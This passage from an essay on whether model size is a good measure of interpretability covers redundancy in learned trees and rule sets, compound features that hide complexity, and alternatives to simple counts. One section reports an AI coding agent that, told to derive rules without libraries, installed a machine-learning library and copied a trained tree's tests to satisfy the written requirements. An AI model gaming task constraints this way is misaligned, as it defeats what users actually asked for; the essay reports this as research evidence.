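### What happens when part of the model is small

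Many problems that are hard in general become manageable when one quantity stays small. Ordyniak and colleagues look for methods whose running time has the form f(*k*) × *n*^*c*, where *n* is the size of the input, *k* is the small quantity and *c* is a constant. The function f can grow very fast, but as long as *k* is small, the running time stays reasonable even for large *n*.

| Model | What stays small | What becomes manageable |
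|---|---|---|
| Set or list | number of rules | all four problems |
| Set or list | literals per rule | none of them |
| Set or list | literals per rule and number of features to change | smallest contrastive explanation |
| OBDD | width | smallest sufficient reason |
| Tree | number of leaves of the rarer class | smallest sufficient reason |

These results support counting rules more than counting literals. Yu and colleagues' argument against putting the number of rules first makes sense for someone who has to read the rules, but whether a program can feasibly explain a set or list depends on the number of rules. Keeping the rules short doesn't guarantee that it can, because a model can have thousands of short rules.

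A person could also follow the method in the row about contrastive explanations. The program picks a rule for the other class and makes the changes needed to satisfy it. If an earlier rule now applies, the program changes one more feature to break that rule, trying each possibility in turn. With at most *a* literals per rule and at most *k* changes, there are at most a^k sequences to try for each target rule. If rules have three literals and the applicant will change no more than two things, there are at most nine. In the four-rule list, the method succeeds without backtracking for the input x = 1, y = 0, z = 0.

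For OBDDs, the relevant measure is width, not the total number of nodes. The smoke alarm's room-by-room diagram gets longer with every room, but even in its complete form it never has more than three nodes in a layer. A long, narrow diagram can therefore be easier to explain than a shorter, wider one.

Ordyniak and colleagues suggest in a 2025 version of their study that such results can help people choose between interpretable models, since some explanations are harder to generate for decision sets than for trees. But "fast" is relative to the model's own size, and few people would rather check the ten-room smoke alarm's tree, which has 2,047 leaves, than its decision set, which has ten rules. If the alarm goes off, the rule that applies is already a sufficient reason. If it stays quiet, the reader can find a sufficient reason by picking one silent detector in each room. This is easy because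 no two rules share a feature, so blocking one rule never triggers another.

### Redundancy in models that programs learned

The examples so far are constructed, so they don't show how often the reasons for a learned model's predictions are hard to see. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev measured this with trees from two programs, ITI and Interpretable AI, and with lists from CN2, a well-known rule learner. For each case, they took the explanation a reader would get by default, which was the path in a tree or the result of a simple recipe in a list. A program then removed features until the explanation was irreducible, and they recorded the share of features removed.

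On the datasets with the most redundancy, an average of about 60% of the literals were superfluous in Interpretable AI's trees and about 50% in CN2's lists. The share was higher in ITI's trees. For some individual cases it was between 80% and 100%, but many datasets also had cases with no superfluous literals.

The figures for lists may also depend on the method. As described, the experiment added a literal for every earlier rule, including rules that predict the same class. In the four-rule list, this would add the superfluous x = 1. A reader who skipped same-class rules, as the paper recommends elsewhere, would have less redundancy to remove.

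One published tree for diagnosing coronary artery disease has paths with 19 tests. Marques-Silva and Ignatiev found that at least ten of the tests on one such path were superfluous. They had to do this by hand because they couldn't get the tree in a format that a program could read. A person can therefore shorten a long explanation considerably, at least if that person is an expert in logic. It remains open whether any of the other nine tests are also superfluous.

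Their study left out decision sets because rules for different classes can conflict. Siala, Planes and Marques-Silva (2025), in *On Trustworthy Rule-Based Models and Explanations*, examined decision sets and gave a condition under which a reader can explain a prediction by quoting the rule that applies. If no two rules for different classes can apply to the same case, and no rule contains a redundant literal, the features in the rule that applies are a sufficient reason for the prediction.

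They distinguish two ways a literal can be redundant. It is locally redundant if it follows from the rest of the rule and known facts. If only adults have a salary, "age over 10" adds nothing to a rule that already requires a salary. It is globally redundant if dropping it makes the rule cover more cases, but only ones that other rules for the same class already cover. "No savings" in Ana's path is globally redundant because the tree also approves people who have both a job and savings.

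The researchers then checked models from widely used programs, treating each path in a tree as a rule. The percentages are the average share of literals that were redundant, counting only models with at least one redundant literal.

| Program | Models checked | Average rules | With local redundancy | With global redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| scikit-learn, trees | 175 | 35 | 123 (7%) | 175 (33%) |
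| Interpretable AI, trees | 177 | 17 | 82 (3%) | 135 (10%) |
| Orange, decision sets | 115 | 175 | 1 (0%) | 13 (0%) |
| Boomer, decision sets | 164 | 97 | 6 (0%) | 20 (0%) |

All the trees in this table are for classification. Every scikit-learn tree that the researchers could check within an hour contained globally redundant literals, which on average made up a third of its literals. Interpretable AI searches for optimal trees instead of adding one test at a time, and its trees were about half as large and much less redundant. In scikit-learn's regression trees, which predict numbers, local redundancy also increased strongly with the number of rules. Both findings support using small models, although most of the optimal trees still had some redundancy.

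The decision sets had almost no redundant literals, but they failed the other part of the condition. About 50% of the pairs of rules with different predictions could apply to the same case in Orange's sets, and 99% in Boomer's. Boomer combines the votes of many rules, so its rules overlap by design. Entire rules were redundant in 16 of the Orange sets and 42 of the Boomer sets. Judged only by their redundant literals, these sets would look far easier to explain than the trees, but a reader can't rely on one rule alone in either kind of set.

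### Small models, software and imperfect explanations

These results do not show that a person will fail with a model of ten rules. NP-completeness describes how the work can grow as models get larger, and checking any single small model takes a finite amount of work. The theory of small parameters is also of little help here. For a list with ten rules, the bound that Ordyniak and colleagues prove on the quantity driving the running time is 3 × 2³⁰, or about 3.2 billion. This bound is enough to prove that a method exists, but it doesn't predict how long a reader would need.

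Marques-Silva and Ignatiev did not give the test in *No silver bullet* to people. They consider it unrealistic to expect an average reader to find the right answers, but their experiments measured redundancy in the answers produced by a mechanical recipe. The closest evidence from readers comes from two other studies. People answered most of Piltaver and colleagues' explanation questions correctly, but they did worse on Lage and colleagues' counterfactual questions than when applying the rules. Neither study tested whether people could find irreducible reasons. The measurements of redundancy in learned models also provide little evidence about very small sets, because the average Orange set in the 2025 study had 175 rules.

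Software can often do the checking instead. Ignatiev and Marques-Silva used SAT solvers to explain decision lists and found the solvers very efficient on the kind of lists people use in practice. Listing all the explanations for a case was usually feasible too. In *No silver bullet*, checking an explanation for redundancy took a small fraction of a second. These programs are not guaranteed to be fast, but the worst cases seem to be rare.

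A person can sometimes check the program's answer without finding it themselves. In the four-rule list, someone told "y = 0 and z = 0" only has to confirm that these values block rules 1 and 3. A smaller list has fewer rules to check. But this shortcut fails when the reason holds only because one rule applies when another doesn't, as in the example where x1 and x2 were enough.

Relying on software also weakens the case for small rule models. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* (2022) reports that programs can also explain random forests and other collections of trees efficiently in practice, although these models are far too large to read. If readers see only the program's explanation, the size of the model matters much less to them.

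Some readers may not want an irreducible reason. A tree path with unnecessary tests is still a correct explanation, and the doctors who found short rules unconvincing might prefer it. The missing conditions in decision lists are a more serious problem because they make the explanation wrong. An applicant who hears that a guarantor was the reason for approval might give up a job and then lose the loan. Unnecessary conditions, such as "no savings" in Ana's path, can also mislead readers who take them for causes.

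One irreducible reason may also give too little information. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) points out that two reasons for the same prediction can differ on many features, and proves that the number of smallest reasons can grow exponentially with the size of the tree. When every detector in the ten-room smoke alarm is silent, there are 1,024 smallest reasons for "quiet", one for each way of picking one detector per room. A printed list of them would be too long to be useful, even though the decision set has only ten rules.

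Other reasons are too long for people to take in, even though every part is needed. *On Computing Probabilistic Abductive Explanations* therefore studies explanations that make a prediction very likely instead of certain. Under the loan policy, if all combinations are equally common, an applicant with a job is approved three times out of four. "You have a job" is shorter than Ana's full reason, but people who were nearly refused would get the same explanation.

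## What are the arguments for and against using size as the measure?

The argument for using size as the measure requires only that size can be counted reliably, that a program can minimise it, and that minimising it usually helps readers more than it harms them, even if some smaller models are no easier to understand.

### What a count offers

Two people who apply the same size formula to the same decision set get the same number, with almost no effort. Human judgments are less stable. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025), a review of 362 publications on evaluating explanations of AI systems, calls tests with people the gold standard but also describes their weaknesses. Ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and people's cultural background. People tend to trust a prediction more when it comes with an explanation, often without examining the explanation.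 Developers who evaluate their own systems are prone to confirmation bias. Calculating size avoids these problems, although somebody still has to choose the formula.

A program can also minimise a count, and sometimes prove that it has succeeded. CORELS, a learner by Angelino, Rudin and colleagues, looks for the decision list that minimises

(share of training cases misclassified) + λ × (number of rules)

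where λ is the price of a rule and the default does not count as one. With two classes, a list that consists only of a default can get at least half of the cases right, so its total is at most 0.5. If λ = 0.01, no list with more than 50 rules can beat it. CORELS builds lists from the top down. If the mistakes and rules so far already cost more than the best complete list it has found, it discards every list that starts the same way. When the search ends, CORELS has proved that no list made from the same candidate conditions has a lower total. People could not supply the scores for such a search, because the program has to compare far more lists than anyone could read.

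CORELS was accurate even though it aims for short lists. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) compared 12 interpretable learners on eight datasets. The two strongest rule learners were CORELS and SLIPPER, an older program that adds up weighted rules.

Rudin defends sparsity, which means having few parts, as a design goal for high-stakes decisions. One argument is that each additional input gives a clerk another chance to make a mistake. If 1% of entries are wrong, a form with five entries has a 5% chance of containing a mistake, and a form with 130 entries has a 73% chance. But Rudin also holds that what makes a model interpretable depends on the domain, and does not equate sparsity with interpretability.

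Size is easiest to defend as a measure when two models of the same type differ in little besides size. For example, deleting a redundant literal from a decision set leaves its layout and predictions unchanged and gives people less to read.

Size limits also guard against overfitting. Krishnamoorthy (2026), in *Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data*, proves a version of this for classifiers that add up at most *B* weighted components, chosen from *N* candidates. With probability at least 1 − δ, every such classifier satisfies

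true error ≤ training error + √(2(*B* + 1) log(e*n*/(*B* + 1)) / *n*) + √(log(2 C(*N*, *B*)/δ) / 2*n*)

where *n* is the number of training cases and C(*N*, *B*) is the number of ways to choose *B* components from *N*. With 10,000 cases, 1,000 candidates and δ = 0.05, the true error can exceed the training error by at most 18 percentage points for 10 components, and by at most 46 for 100. These are loose ceilings, and the actual gaps are usually much smaller. Like Occam's razor, they concern prediction and not reading.

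### Conditions that differ in difficulty

Freitas objected that replacing a sensible feature with a baffling one doesn't change a model's size. A recent example comes from RPTE, a learner that adds up contributions from a few small trees (Krishnamoorthy, 2026, *Learning Auditable Classifier Models*). One of its rules for heart disease requires the code for a patient's type of chest pain, minus the code for a heart scan result, to be more than 2.5. This counts as one condition, just as "age over 50" would. A doctor could do the subtraction but would struggle to say what the result means.

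Krishnamoorthy acknowledges that counting conditions ignores how difficult each one is and how familiar the reader is with the subject. A defender of counting could respond by weighting each feature, so that an obscure laboratory value counts for more than age. A program can minimise a weighted count as easily as a plain one. However, the weights depend on who reads the model, so two researchers may no longer get the same number. Another response is to remove, before training, the features that readers cannot understand. That keeps the count simple, but it takes an expert's time and may reduce accuracy.

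### Turning ten literals into one

A count can also fall because somebody has moved part of the logic out of sight. Suppose the lender uses this decision set:

```
IF job = 1       AND savings = 1     THEN approve
IF job = 1       AND guarantor = 1   THEN approve
IF savings = 1   AND guarantor = 1   THEN approve
IF customer = 1  AND arrears = 0     THEN approve
IF homeowner = 1 AND job = 1         THEN approve
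DEFAULT: refuse
```

It has ten literals, so its size is 11 by the formula of Ordyniak and colleagues. Now the lender adds a column called "safe" to the data, with the value 1 for every applicant who meets at least one of the five conditions:

```
IF safe = 1   THEN approve
DEFAULT: refuse
```

The size is now 2, and every applicant gets the same decision as before. The trick works for any policy. Even if "safe" were the output of a neural network with millions of weights, the decision set would still have size 2.

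Replacing each defined feature with its definition before counting brings the size back to 11. But many features that look basic are themselves calculated. Body mass index combines height and weight, and a credit score may combine dozens of facts. A doctor reads "body mass index over 30" as one familiar idea, much like one of Miller's chunks, so writing out the formula would overstate the reader's work. Someone therefore has to decide which definitions readers already know.

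The protection against overfitting weakens in the same way. The bound for budgeted classifiers assumes a fixed list of candidate components. If the lender invents "safe" after looking at which applicants repaid their loans, a classifier with that single component can fit chance patterns in the data as closely as a large one.

Compound features can unintentionally hide complexity by lowering a count. RPTE's trees can test combinations of two variables, such as a product or a pair of conditions, and each test counts once. Across 12 datasets, mostly medical, its models had 72 conditions on average, compared with 127 when Krishnamoorthy allowed only the original features. If all 72 conditions involved two variables, a reader would see 144 mentions of variables, which is more than 127. The combinations also seemed to make the models more accurate, so part of the reduction may be a real simplification,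 but we can't tell how much from the count alone.

Rules written as computer code leave even more room for this. Kumar and colleagues built CLIPPER, which asks a language model to write one rule at a time as a Python function. On tables of data, the median number of rules ranged from 4.5 to 13.5 across settings, which the researchers consider well within what people can inspect. Only the prompt limits each of these rules to a single AND of conditions; the software would also run more complicated code. In another task, CLIPPER learned to extract values such as a laboratory result from medical notes. The median was six rules for each type of value, but those rules contained about 82 lines of code. Kumar and colleagues report both numbers. A reader given only the rule count would have expected something about as long as the lender's decision set.

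### When a learner minimises the count

Even if size predicts readability well among existing models, it may do so less well among models that a program has made as small as possible. Suppose that, of two equally accurate models, one has four plain literals that take a reader two seconds each, and the other has two such literals and an obscure one that takes ten seconds. A learner that minimises literals will pick the second model, although it takes 14 seconds to read and the first takes eight. The learner searches through many candidates, so it is good at finding the unusual ones that are short but hard to read. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Yu and colleagues' learner often returned decision sets of size 1, which are an extreme case.

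Kumar and colleagues had a related problem when they asked AI coding agents to write classifiers. They wanted the agents to work out rules by examining examples, and required a short sequence of if-then rules with no imported libraries. An agent called Sol installed an existing machine learning library in 10 of its 24 runs. In one run, it trained a decision tree and copied the tree's tests into its answer, which met every written requirement. After the researchers explicitly banned this approach, Sol's average error rose from 20.7% to 22.9%. The loophole was in a rule about form, but an agent could exploit a size limit in the same way, because it only has to satisfy what the limit counts.

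Defenders of size can reply that a learner also has to be accurate, which excludes most useless models, and that an expert can reject the odd ones that remain. Size then narrows the choice of models, and a person makes the final decision. This assumes that the expert has other models to choose from, which is often true. Krishnamoorthy removed one feature at a time from two medical datasets and trained RPTE again. The ten alternatives selected for comparison all ranked patients almost as well as the original. In one, a rule about tumours used the variation in area instead of the variation in radius and picked out exactly the same patients. A doctor who dislikes a condition in a rule may therefore be able to get a different model that performs almost as well.

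### Two trees of the same depth

*How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026), a study of AI agents, shows how much two models with the same measured complexity can differ. It analysed 80 language models, each trained by other researchers to follow a hidden decision tree. Researchers call such systems model organisms and use them to test methods for discovering what a language model has learned. Each model recommended whether to buy a car, based on details such as its brand, price and condition. The hidden trees were one to four tests deep.

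An AI agent saw ten recommendations, usually with extra information from a tool that examines the language model, and wrote down the rule it thought produced them. A second agent used that rule to predict 90 further recommendations. For one tree of depth 3, all nine methods in the study predicted every recommendation correctly. For another tree of the same depth, the average accuracy was 63%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

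The trees' leaves had random labels, so in the first tree most of the tests led to the same answer either way. The whole tree amounted to "yes if the car is used". The second tree really did depend on brand, price and number of seats. To measure this difference, Wang and colleagues calculated how accurately the best rule about a single detail could imitate each tree:

| Depth | Trees that one detail reproduces exactly | Average accuracy of the best one-detail rule |
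|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 of 20 | 100% |
| 2 | 10 of 20 | 82.8% |
| 3 | 2 of 20 | 80.3% |
| 4 | 0 of 20 | 70.5% |

Deeper trees were harder to imitate on average, so depth had some value as a measure. But among trees of the same depth, this accuracy still correlated with how well the methods recovered the rule, with correlations from 0.46 to 0.78 across methods.

A defender of size could point out that a good learner would have deleted the pointless tests and reduced the first tree to a depth of 1. This applies to the most striking example but not to the whole result, because a tree may agree with a one-detail rule in 95% of cases and still be large in its smallest version if the other cases need many more tests. The agents also never saw the trees. They had to infer a rule from ten examples, which is closer to Feldman's experiments on learning concepts than to reading a printed model.

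### What recent papers count

Current reviews treat brevity as one quality among several. Dembinsky and colleagues sort the metrics they found into 41 groups and judge explanations by seven qualities, including parsimony, plausibility and fidelity to the model. Their review covers explanations of systems that people cannot read directly, but they note that many of the metrics also suit readable models.

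Papers that propose new learners still tend to lead with a count of the model's parts. Krishnamoorthy's study of budgeted classifiers uses an "audit-load proxy", the number of fitted parts that a reviewer would have to inspect. It compares two versions of its own method, IAIML, with four other learners on 40 datasets. The four are RuleFit, which adds up weighted rules and individual features; XGBoost and LightGBM, which add up many trees; and EBM, which adds up a curve for each feature and a surface for some pairs of features.

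| Learner | What counts as one part | Average parts | Average AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| IAIML-A | a pattern, feature or pair term | 120 | 0.9048 |
| IAIML-R | a pattern or feature | 122 | 0.9105 |
| RuleFit | a rule or feature | 131 | 0.9118 |
| XGBoost | a leaf | 1,708 | 0.9168 |
| EBM | a cell in a table of values | 3,273 | 0.9188 |
| LightGBM | a leaf | 3,415 | 0.9174 |

Krishnamoorthy warns that the proxy understates RuleFit's complexity. Krishnamoorthy estimates that a RuleFit rule typically has three or four conditions, whereas an IAIML pattern has at most two. At three conditions per part, RuleFit's 131 parts would contain 393 conditions, compared with at most 240 for IAIML-A. However, the estimate comes from the settings of RuleFit's trees, not from a count of the rules. Some of those trees had only five leaves, and the paths in a balanced tree of that size average 2.4 conditions.

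By contrast, the count for EBM overstates how hard the model is to understand, because a reviewer would normally look at its curves, not at thousands of separate cells. On one breast cancer dataset with 30 features, EBM has more than 12,000 units by a similar count, but 30 of its graphs are enough to show the effect of every individual feature.

Krishnamoorthy reports how many conditions RPTE and competing models contain and how many a reader consults for one prediction. RuleFit and RPTE contain about the same number, 78 and 72 on average, but a reader consults 78 per prediction with RuleFit and 30 with RPTE. EBM has by far the largest models, but a reader consults only 29 conditions per prediction.

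Neither number shows how the conditions interact. In an additive model, several rules can apply to the same person, and the reader has to add up their weights. Krishnamoorthy therefore also considers how many rules apply at once, which in RuleFit can be 20 or more. Some raise the prediction and others lower it, often because of the same variable. RPTE lets each variable appear in only one tree, although the terms it adds outside the trees can still share variables. On a heart disease dataset, RuleFit has 64 conditions and RPTE has 75, but Krishnamoorthy argues that RPTE's are easier to audit because a reader can consider each tree separately. This is plausible, but Krishnamoorthy did not test it on readers.

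### Alternatives and what they cost

Freitas recommends treating accuracy and size as separate goals instead of adding them together. The result is a Pareto front, the set of models for which no alternative is at least as good on both goals and better on one. A weighted total can miss some of these models. Suppose a lender can choose between two rules with 30 errors, five rules with 24 errors, and six rules with 14 errors. The five-rule model has a lower total than the two-rule model only if each rule counts as less than two errors, and a lower total than the six-rule model only if each rule counts as more than ten. No weight satisfies both conditions, so a learner that minimises the total will never return the five-rule model. A lender whose form has room for only five rules would want to know about it.

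The disadvantage is that a front rarely narrows the choice to one model. Five of the six learners in the audit-load table are on the front, and LightGBM is left out because EBM has fewer parts and a higher AUC. Moving from RuleFit to XGBoost raises AUC by 0.005 but adds almost 1,600 parts, and someone still has to decide whether the gain is worth the added size. Any fault in the part count also carries over to the front.

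Reporting several counts together makes it harder to hide complexity. Li, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *BRP-GABLE*, report the number of terms in a model and the share of terms with only one condition. They read the two jointly because a model made almost entirely of one-condition terms can still be very long. In several of their simulations, BRP-GABLE and RuleFit had similar numbers of terms, but a much larger share of BRP-GABLE's terms had only one condition. The total alone would not have shown this difference. When the true relationship was a smooth curve, BRP-GABLE had more terms than RuleFit but also a larger share with one condition. The two counts then favour different models, and choosing between them requires a judgment about readers. Reporting several counts also means a researcher can emphasise the most flattering one.

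A more ambitious option is to fit a formula to people's answers and let the learner optimise that. Virgolin and colleagues did this in 2020 for mathematical formulas. They surveyed people about how well they could work with various formulas, and fitted this score to the responses:

79.1 − 0.2 × (symbols) − 0.5 × (operations) − 3.4 × (operations such as sine) − 4.5 × (such operations applied directly to one another)

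Adding another variable to a sum introduces two symbols and one operation, which lowers the score by 0.9. Applying a sine to a variable lowers it by 4.1, even though it adds only one symbol. When Virgolin and colleagues searched for formulas using the score instead of size, the results were at least as accurate for the same balance between accuracy and simplicity.

Nobody seems to have fitted such a score for decision sets, but measurements by Lage and colleagues suggest what one might look like. In their experiments, each line added about one second and each new concept about six. At those rates, the lender's original decision set scores six seconds for its six lines. The version with "safe" scores nine, because it has three lines, including the definition, and one new concept. Introducing "safe" cut the size from 11 to 2, but it would make the fitted score worse.

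Such a score is expensive to obtain because researchers have to test many people, and it may not transfer to readers who already know what "safe" means. It is also a proxy. A learner that optimises it will favour models that score well for reasons the survey didn't cover, so researchers would have to test the resulting models on people again.
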